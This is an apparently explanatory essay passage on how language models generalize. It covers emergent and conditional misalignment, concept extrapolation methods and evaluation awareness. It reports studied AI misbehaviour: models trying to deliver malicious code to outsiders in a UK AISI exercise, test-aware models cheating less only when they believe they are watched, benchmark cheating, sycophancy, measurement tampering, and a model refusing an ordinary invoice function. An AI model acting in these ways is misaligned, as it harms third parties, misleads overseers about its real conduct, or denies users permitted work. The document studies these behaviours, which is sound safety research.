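Betley and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which weighs a hypothesis by how well it predicts the data and how plausible it was beforehand:

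P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

A modern assistant would hardly ever give only outdated bird names, so the examples are strong evidence against the hypothesis that the assistant is modern. But they fit two other hypotheses equally well, that the assistant speaks from the 19th century on every topic and that it does so only when someone asks about birds. The choice between these depends on the last term, the model's inductive bias. Pretraining texts include many 19th-century authors, but presumably none who were modern in every respect except when naming birds. Betley and colleagues call this explanation speculative. They also mention a related study of models trained on bad medical advice, in which the narrow version of the behavior was more complex than the broad version, as measured by the size of the weights.

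In these cases, then, models learned something broader than the examples required, which is the opposite of a patchwork.

### Does good behavior spread too?

Training on good behavior can also have broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to a standard training run at OpenAI. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered topics such as deception, harmful advice and cheating on tasks. When the trait data came only from conversations about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health. When the trait data excluded health and science, the model still improved on health.

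The trained model was also harder to push into bad behavior with hostile prompts or further training on bad medical advice. However, the comparison model in the further-training experiment had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some of the resistance seen in that experiment.

### Inside a model that turns bad

Nadaf looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside Qwen2.5-14B, a small model, before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave it identical responses after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The difference in internal activity between the two was similar across four unrelated subjects, which suggests that the model already had a general representation of what kind of person is speaking.

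When Nadaf removed the corresponding directions from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

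These results fit the idea that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning changes which one it plays. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the intervention may have blocked the training's whole effect, not just its spread to other behavior. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs on code, the educational version caused at least as many misaligned answers as the ordinary one, unlike in the original study.

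Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It tended to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, with no significant sign of broader misalignment. Stopping training early avoided the problem in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. A model can therefore learn the narrow task before any broader change, which may come only with more training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates depend heavily on who or what judges the answers, and that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

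### Broad behavior behind a narrow trigger

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that good examples may only confine a model's bad character to certain contexts. If models learn broad characters, good examples should be able to replace the bad character with a good one. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

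The same thing happened when the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions at most 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% with an added instruction to format answers as Python strings, which made the questions look more like the training data. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the bad code worked better, but the formatting instruction still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it. Models trained on the educational version of the code also had a trigger. When prompts mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

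Developers also use inoculation prompting. During training on bad examples, they add an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behavior, then leave it out when they use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the behavior, training is less likely to change the model's general character. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used this method in training its models.

Inoculation usually works on ordinary questions, but it can also create triggers. In one experiment, the training data contained harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, and the added instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With it, they did so nearly every time. They also did so fairly often when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Like the truth probes that ignored "not",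 the trigger responded to both an instruction and its opposite.

Wording only partly explains which prompts bring back the suppressed behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were better at bringing it back if they produced internal activity similar to that of the training prompt, and that this similarity predicted their strength better than similarity of wording did. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* suggests a more general cause. If the training data has a fixed feature, such as the same instruction every time, the model may learn the behavior only for prompts with that feature, and this may account for part of inoculation's apparent success. Dubiński and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, which is closer to how developers use the method, removed the triggers that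 differed from the original instruction. The original instruction still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

In all these cases, the model's bad behavior was broad, but whether it appeared depended on something narrow, such as fish or Python strings. The same model had both a general character and a patchwork of conditions for showing it.

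Ordinary training creates such conditions too. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for them in released models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary function for a website, apparently because the request contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". The team looked specifically for failures, so their results can't show how common these are, but most kinds persisted when the team reworded the prompts.

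Murray and colleagues blame how developers assemble training data. One batch of examples might teach a model to correct mistakes and another to refuse fraud, but neither shows clearly where the behavior should stop. For Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, they traced many of the failures to accidental patterns in particular batches. The models could correct or refuse, but had learned the wrong conditions for doing so.

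### A shared concept or wider coverage?

When training on explanations improves a model's behavior, the model may have come to share the concept behind the examples. It may instead have learned a larger number of narrow rules, since explanations mention more situations than examples alone do.

Li and colleagues compared these possibilities by writing three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one added many detailed subrules, with about as much text as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful conduct. This supports the second possibility, because subrules widen coverage without explaining anything. Reasons had a clearer advantage on one particular problem, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify doing harm:

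| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

One would expect this if reasons help a model interpret a rule as its authors meant it. A rule's wording can often be stretched to permit something harmful, but this is harder when the rule's purpose is clear.

Another result from Anthropic favors coverage. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to their chat-based safety training, and the model's behavior on the agentic tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. A model that applied the intended concept of harm everywhere shouldn't have needed this, because having tools doesn't affect whether blackmail is wrong. The safe behavior the model learned was apparently tied to the format of an ordinary chat, much as misalignment became tied to fish.

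The best evidence for a shared concept is that what the model learned from the advice examples transferred to its own actions. In those examples it had no tools, no goal of its own and nothing to lose, so rules tied to the wording or format of the conversations would have been useless in the tests. The moral situations in the examples and the tests were more alike. Both involved a reasonable goal that someone could reach by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the team had written the advice to cover the constitution section by section. A set of separate rules about moral situations could therefore have produced the same transfer without a shared concept.

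Alternatively, the model may have learned a character instead of a concept or a set of rules. A model that has learned to speak as a conscientious person would handle an unfamiliar case by drawing on everything in its training data about how such people act. That would explain how advice about other people's dilemmas could affect its own conduct. It would also explain why Sonnet 4 behaved worse under a different name, since the examples had taught it how Claude behaves, not how every AI should. Such a model could apply human concepts of harm and honesty quite well while in character, but stop applying them when something in the prompt suggested that a different character was speaking.

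## Can a concept be extended correctly to cases the labels never covered?

Explanations and well-chosen examples can influence which concept a model learns, but developers can't write them for situations nobody has thought of. Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI and several collaborators have looked for ways to extend a concept safely from the setting where it was defined to a wider one, with little further help from people. They call this concept extrapolation.

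### When features come apart

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use death as an example. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain accompanied it. Today a patient whose heart stops during surgery can be up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. People now generally define death as brain death, and they would have to revise the definition again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

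Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for what happens when the world, or an AI's model of it, changes so that features that used to occur together stop doing so, and a concept defined by those features no longer works as it did. They think this can happen to any concept that lacks a mathematical definition, because such concepts refer to collections of correlated features.

Value splintering is the same problem for a goal or reward. Suppose an AI's goal is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. If the AI learns to tamper with the sensors, low readings no longer guarantee low carbon dioxide. The AI's past rewards fit both the goal of reducing carbon dioxide and the goal of lowering the readings.

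Suppose that every lion in a set of labeled pictures is in a desert and every husky is in snow. A classifier could sort these pictures by animal or by background, but the two rules would give different answers for a picture of a lion in snow. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* gives a similar example, a setting where "small and black" is enough to distinguish dogs from everything else. In the wider world, that rule would count small black rocks as dogs and exclude white poodles. Extending the concept from the dogs themselves, rather than from the rule, would lead to the usual concept of a dog if there is a single natural way to extend it.

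In Armstrong's plan, the AI first generates different extensions that fit its training data, then either finds out which one people meant or acts cautiously enough to satisfy several. It can't list every extension, since even ten features and 200 labels left about 10²⁴⁸ of them. Armstrong told Daniel Filan, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that unlabeled data can narrow the list. In a picture of one handwritten zero above another, a classifier could use any curve as a feature. But if the unlabeled pictures show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit", because those features now differ.

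### Training classifiers to disagree

DivDis, a method from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains several classifiers at once on top of a shared network. They must agree with the labels but give different answers on unlabeled pictures, some of which might show lions in snow. For two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, training minimizes

E(f₁) + E(f₂) + λ₁ I(f₁, f₂) + λ₂ [R(f₁) + R(f₂)]

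E measures errors on the labeled pictures. I is the mutual information between the classifiers' answers on the unlabeled pictures, or how many bits one answer reveals about the other. R keeps each classifier's share of "lion" answers close to an expected share, which prevents a classifier from answering "husky" for every new picture. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of I and R.

Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the opposite of another's answer on new pictures depends on the same features, so training the classifiers to disagree as often as possible would not ensure that they use different ones. If each answers "lion" half the time, the mutual information between their answers is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero when neither answer helps to predict the other, as when one classifier relies on the animal, the other relies on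 the background, and all four combinations of animal and background are equally common.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every labeled picture. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two networks that were not trained to differ. Using extra labels to choose the better of two ordinary networks gave 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background.

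But DivDis implicitly assumes that animal and background are nearly independent in the unlabeled pictures. If they are mismatched in only 10% of the pictures, the intended pair of classifiers would agree 90% of the time. With lions and huskies equally common, the classifiers' mutual information would be about 0.53 bits, so the training objective would push them away from the right answer. D-BAT, an alternative, trains each new classifier to disagree with earlier ones on every unlabeled picture, so it works best when the features always conflict.

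Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), who had developed neither method, confirmed this when they tested both in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of unlabeled pictures didn't suit the method. Replacing the best choice of network and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two classifiers gave no meaningful improvement, although the ability to produce many candidates is supposed to be an advantage of these methods.

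ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, requires disagreement on only some of the unlabeled pictures. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a version that first finds the pictures on which two classifiers already come closest to disagreeing. For each unlabeled picture x, it computes

P₁(lion | x) × P₂(husky | x)

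where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the classifiers give to those answers. It selects the pictures with the highest products and trains the classifiers to minimize

−log P₁(lion | x) − log P₂(husky | x)

on them. It then does the same with the two answers swapped. The search for controversial images of lions and race cars minimized the same kind of quantity, but by changing the images instead of the classifiers.

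ACE requires the user to specify the minimum share of unlabeled pictures on which the concepts differ. With 1,000 pictures and a minimum of 10%, it would by default select 50 for each direction of disagreement. In tests on six datasets, ACE outperformed the other methods when the minimum was at or just below the actual share. It did poorly when the minimum was set to 50% and the concepts differed less often than that. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the classifiers can no longer satisfy it easily, but they admit that they chose their cutoff partly by looking at the right answers.

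Disagreement also doesn't guarantee that either classifier has found the intended concept. Daniels and colleagues warn that classifiers might disagree because of unrelated features. For instance, if some of the new pictures came from another camera, two classifiers could both sort pictures by background and differ only in how they treat the ones from that camera.

### Choosing between the candidates

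Once one classifier sorts by animal and another by background, a single label for a lion in snow can show which is right. Lee and colleagues have people label the pictures on which the classifiers differ most. They used 16 labels by default, but one was sometimes enough. Their method, DivDis, did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128. One of those methods retrained a network's last layer.

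A person can also choose between classifiers without labeling any new pictures. Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, then mapped which part of an image each classifier used. One used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so anyone who knew the labels were about vehicles could pick the right classifier from the maps for one training image.

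Sometimes the structure of the problem determines which classifier is right. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on simulated cases in which an AI might tamper with measurements to hide a bad outcome, such as a diamond missing from a vault. "The diamond is safe" and "the measurements indicate it is safe" agree in the trusted training data. They disagree only when the measurements look good but the outcome is bad, so the right classifier is the one that answers "no" in those cases. On this task, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method, which examined the individual measurements for signs of tampering. On a second task, ACE beat the baseline methods but not the tampering-detection method.

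### ACE and the coin

Aligned AI also tried ACE on CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of going for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues' agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards. ACE compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

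A person could then tell the agent which reward was right by choosing between two pictures, each typical of one reward. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The team also trained a "prudent" agent, which maximized the average of the two rewards without a human choosing between them. They tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

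| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent sometimes went back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent stayed at the wall, jumping. The ACE agent's score therefore doesn't come only from surviving longer. However, the standard agent never trained on levels with moved coins, as the ACE agent did. To measure how much this extra training helped, the team would have needed to train another agent on the same levels with the wrong reward. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

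Aligned AI has applied for a patent on ACE, and people connected with it took part in both this test and the image experiments. Benoit and colleagues tested the competing methods, so their results provide little evidence about ACE.

The prudent agent's method could fail with other rewards. In CoinRun, neither reward can exceed 1, and an agent can usually get the coin and still reach the end. But Armstrong also discusses an AI trained on videos of happy people, which might come to value the videos instead of the people. Suppose one plan scores 1,000 for videos and 1 for people, and another scores 100 for each. Averaging the scores favors the first plan, 500.5 to 100. Adding their base-10 logarithms favors the second, 4 to 3, because a very high score on one goal compensates less for a low score on the other.

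### Agents that ask for help

An agent could also ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CoinRun. One agent was trained on levels with the coin at the end, and another, the mentor, on levels where the coin had been moved. The first agent handed control to the mentor for a step whenever it was unsure, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a cutoff.

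The agent got the coin more often with help than without, but it mostly asked for help at the far-right wall. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what had changed since training. Asking at random times worked significantly better, probably because the mentor then took over before the agent had passed the coin.

The researchers also had the agent ask for help when an anomaly detector found an unfamiliar image or unfamiliar activity inside the agent. At best, this did about as well as asking at random.

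To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the mentor should take over. Both did far better than the earlier methods. The first controller received the game's images, and it called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second received only the agent's internal activity. It called the mentor 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and it tended to do so near ledges, where the test levels often had coins.

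Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activity probably doesn't represent the coin at all. A probe trained to detect the coin would have tested this more directly, but their conclusion fits the earlier finding that hiding the coin didn't discernibly change such an agent's estimate of its future reward. The Waterbirds networks, by contrast, represented the birds but gave them too little weight. If an agent has no feature for the coin, reweighting its features can't make it go for the coin, and its uncertainty can't show that the coin has moved. ACE could still separate the coin from the end of the level because it learned its candidate rewards from images of the game.

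### Training a model to ignore a feature

If developers know which feature a model should ignore, they can train it to ignore that feature even when the feature predicts every training label. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for this called reliance shaping. They built a set of 2,066 training pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. To find how the model represented the background, they showed it 64 other birds, each once on land and once on water. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two backgrounds as the background direction, v.

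Training then minimized

task error + λ × average of ν²

where ν measures how much the model's answer depends on the background direction. In the simplest version, ν is how quickly the score for "waterbird" changes as the internal activity moves along v. For the duck in a forest, the penalty would reduce the forest's −3 toward zero, so the duck's +2 would determine the answer.

The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how the team measured reliance. The result also depended on which direction the team used. When they kept the model's representations fixed, accuracy was about 90% with the average difference but about 80% with the direction found by a probe. A probe's direction can detect the background well even if the model's activity changes along a different direction when the background changes.

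A penalty on internal activity can also change how the model represents the feature. Fel and colleagues found three ways in which the background could escape it, or escape a probe that uses the original direction:

- **A new direction:** When the penalty stayed on the original direction, training moved the background information to another one. Recalculating the direction often enough fixed this. In one test, doing so every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.
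- **Erasure:** Under some versions of the penalty, the model stopped representing the background. It then couldn't use the background as a shortcut, but nobody could use its internal activity to monitor the background either.
- **A nonlinear code:** The background information remained, but in a form that an ordinary probe couldn't read.

To see how a nonlinear code works, suppose the model represents the background with two numbers. For land they are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and for water they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with each pair equally common. The averages for land and water are both (0, 0), and no weighted sum of the two numbers separates land from water. But their product is 1 for land and −1 for water.

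The team saw this third escape when they applied existing concept-erasure methods to a middle layer for comparison. After one of these methods, a newly trained linear probe detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. A developer who checked only the erased layer with a linear probe might wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

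Reliance shaping also worked on a problem that was hard to find in the training data. Models trained on people's preferences can become sycophantic, for instance by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. This happened to the language model OLMo 3, although another model, acting as judge, found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. Removing suspicious examples barely helped. Penalizing reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy close to its earlier level while preserving nearly all the improvement on other tasks.

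People may not need to name the shortcut. Fel and colleagues used chest X-rays in which all the patients with a collapsed lung, and no others, had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to judge which of an image model's features were unrelated to the disease. Besides drains, it flagged heart-monitor electrodes and text at the edge of the image. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without shaping and 56.0% for a model trained on balanced data. Several versions of shaping based on Claude's judgments matched or exceeded 56.0%.

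This still required X-rays in which disease and drains weren't correlated. The team calculated the directions from 600 other images in which all four combinations of disease and drain were equally common, although Claude's version didn't use the drain labels. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changed a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

### What people have to supply

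These methods need different things from people, as the choice between refusing harm and refusing alarming words shows:

| Method | What it needs besides labels | In the refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Several classifiers (DivDis, ACE) | Unlabeled cases where the candidates differ, and a way to choose between them | A verdict on "How do I kill a frozen program?" |
| Asking for help | An available expert, and an agent that asks in time | Someone to judge requests while the assistant is in use |
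| Reliance shaping | The feature to ignore, and examples that isolate it | Pairs of requests that differ in alarming words but not in harm |

Training several classifiers requires the least foresight, because people only have to recognize the right answer when they see it. This is easy when choosing between two pictures. It would be harder if an advanced AI's candidate goals involved concepts people don't have, since the person choosing might not understand how the goals differ.

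Reliance shaping depends on a person or another model recognizing that a feature shouldn't matter. This is easy when the feature is a forest behind a duck, but harder when it is alarming words, which are sometimes evidence of harm. A model trained to ignore them completely might miss threats.

### Discovery or decision?

People agree that a lion in snow is a lion, so a classifier's label for it can be right or wrong. But people sometimes disagree about how to extend their own concepts. Armstrong told Filan that some concepts have one obvious extension (a repainted car is still a car), while others have several. The everyday concept of temperature, for example, developed into both a quantity in physics and the study of how hot things feel. Armstrong doesn't think there is a "true essence of human value" to discover.

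Terri Schiavo's case shows how a value can be extended in several ways. Her heart was beating and she wasn't brain-dead, so she was alive by both the old and the new definition of death. A better definition of death therefore wouldn't have settled whether to keep her alive. In most people, being alive goes together with being able to think, feel and form wishes, so we can't tell from judgments about ordinary cases how much each matters.

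In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive, trained to raise a company's share price, that starts making partly sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue. Shareholders receive the prototypes. The government then bans further production and the company shuts down, but the shareholders gain status from their rare and helpful teddies, as the AI had planned.

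The effect on the shareholders is fairly easy to judge by comparing what they gained with what they lost. It is harder to judge whether creating the teddies was wrong. Armstrong could imagine answering either way, and thinks a person's verdict may depend on whether they first compare the teddies to pets or to servants created to want to serve. He calls human values "under- (but not un-)defined" because people still rule out many answers. Hardly anyone would conclude, for instance, that the AI should have hacked the stock ticker.

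The history of equality shows why it is hard to separate discovery from decision. Armstrong sees a fairly straight path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the men who wrote that sentence didn't intend it. One could call this a discovery, because the reasons for treating men as equals applied to women too. But a model trained on the writers' own verdicts would have learned that women couldn't vote, and the more accurately it matched those labels, the less likely it would have been to extend the principle. To reach the later view, it would have needed the reasons behind the principle and some basis for giving those reasons priority over the labels.

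We could distinguish the two by giving informed people the relevant analogies in different orders. If they reached the same verdict whatever the order, their shared concept probably already supported it, and a model might be able to predict it. If the order changed their verdicts, there would be no settled answer for a model to predict. Asking one person to choose, as in CoinRun, would then give that person's decision rather than reveal what everyone had meant. Averaging the candidates wouldn't help either when the choice is whether to continue life support.

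People usually decide together how to extend a concept to new cases. Franklin and colleagues observe that much of the legal work of parliaments consists of clarifying concepts for new situations, and in Schiavo's case the courts had to decide. An AI could help by pointing out that two ways of extending a concept give different answers, and by explaining what would follow from each. If it adopted one without asking, it would be making a decision that people hadn't yet made.

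## Does the difference matter for safety while behavior is the same?

An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests one reason it matters which rule a model has learned, even when the model does the right thing. AISI gave eight models cybersecurity exercises in 100 simulated settings. Each exercise had a target the model was allowed to attack, and AISI recorded whether the model also attacked an outsider, such as a volunteer who maintains free software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning in the runs where it held back.

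| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
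| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same record on deliveries, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or off limits, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. If those were their real reasons, GPT-5.5 would be more dangerous than Opus 5.5 wherever the obstacles were smaller. Two later and more capable OpenAI models attacked more often, but their training and their stated reasons for holding back were also different.

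### Audits sample, optimizers search

Suppose a model scores answers for harmlessness, and its concept of harm differs from the intended one on 1 in 10,000 possible answers. An auditor who checks 1,000 random answers has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905) of finding no mismatches.

Suppose another system generates 100,000 answers and uses the one with the highest score. About ten of them will be mismatches, and the chance that there are none is about 0.005%. If a mismatch has the highest score, the system will use it.

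Much of the argument depends on that "if". If mismatches scored no higher than other answers, a mismatch would win only once in 10,000 searches, however long each search was. The danger comes from mismatches that the scoring model scores too highly. The last column of this table assumes that one mismatch in ten outscores every sound answer.

| Answers searched | Chance of including a mismatch | Chance of picking one |
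|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

Where a scoring model's judgments differ from people's, there is often reason to expect it to rate some answers too highly. Suppose the model has learned to judge harm by looking for alarming words, and the system favors answers that score well on both harmlessness and helpfulness. A user asks how to secretly read an ex's email. A refusal is harmless but doesn't help the user, while full instructions in bland language get top scores for both. An answer that exploits the mismatch avoids the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness that limits sound answers, so it can score higher than any of them.

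This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities rely on them for control. Ordinary answers with high scores tend to be harmless, but searching for high scores turns up different answers, which may score high without being harmless. The search for controversial images of lions and race cars worked similarly.

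A system can also search less hard for the best answer. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, in which a system picks at random from, say, the top 1% of answers instead of taking the best one. Mismatches make up 0.01% of all answers, so even if every one of them ranks in the top 1%, they make up only 1% of that group. The chosen answer is somewhat worse on average, and the risk accumulates over repeated choices. An agent that makes 100 such choices could have a 63% chance of picking at least one mismatch.

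### Smiles and signs of agreement

Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky's dispute over smiles is partly about whether a more intelligent system would escape this problem. In an email exchange, Hibbard (2006) called the galaxy of tiny smiley faces an inconsistent scenario, because it assumes a system intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human. People constantly rely on agreement about how to classify things. Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications will classify things as people do wherever they have a consensus.

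Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying one of them as wanted. In an old story that may not be true, the US Army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because all the tank photographs came from cloudy days. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who wanted a weather detector could have supplied the same pictures and labels. Greater intelligence would help the network distinguish both tanks and weather, but it wouldn't show which one the labels were meant to identify.

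Hibbard has turned out to be largely right about recognition, as the language model's answer about smiley faces suggests. But the part of a system that recognizes what people mean by a smile may not be the part that sets its goals. A system can have a planner that distinguishes a smiley from a human face and a reward that doesn't, if simpler machines set the reward earlier, as in Hibbard's 2001 proposal.

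By 2006 Hibbard had abandoned the fixed recognizer and wanted the system to keep learning what human emotions look like. In a 2004 version, people's agreement would shape the system's definition of happiness, and happiness would then reinforce its other behavior. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, and imagined a system that makes molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could reply that a speaker isn't a person either, so its chirps aren't people's agreement. But if every sign of agreement in training is genuine, the training history fits a reward for the signs as well as it fits a reward for the agreement itself. Low carbon dioxide and low sensor readings are hard to separate for much the same reason.

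Yudkowsky also argued in *Magical Categories* that even a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough for safety. A weak system can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. A far more powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. These would still be human smiles by anyone's definition, so the fault would lie in the choice of target rather than the concept.

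Hibbard later proposed long-term happiness as the target, with several safeguards. One was to count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that killing unhappy people would not raise the score. Another was to combine people's happiness by a method such as averaging, so that adding more people would not in itself raise the score. Each safeguard blocks a bad way to score well that somebody had already thought of, but a powerful search could find others.

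### Good behavior that depends on signs of a test

If every case that developers grade contains some sign of being a test, then "avoid harm" and "avoid harm when this looks like a test" fit all the labels equally well. A model with the second rule would pass every test it could recognize.

Models now often recognize when they are being tested. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the US level within a few months.

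These figures don't show that the models behave well because of what they recognize. A driver already under the speed limit may notice a police car without slowing down. Considering a possibility is also weaker than believing it, and the 96% comes from a single test.

Anthropic uses a measure closer to the question. Investigators examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and that this affects a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

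*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use, where agents came across warnings or restrictions. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but its idea of what the evaluation measured did matter. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions.

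A small experiment comes closer to showing the shortcut. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line names an objective and announces a test, so the result fits what Hsu and Arnesen found. The line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that hadn't been set up as a trap. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

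The same uncertainty affects AISI's table. Mythos 5 attacked most often and considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's more recent models attacked rarely or never but suspected a test much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues themselves say only that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

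Recognition could also make behavior worse. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may conclude that nobody can get hurt. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning made-up results, which was true, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in real life. But models can also be wrong about this. OpenAI has reported that its models showed this kind of belief in 0.76% of internal traffic, where the work was real.

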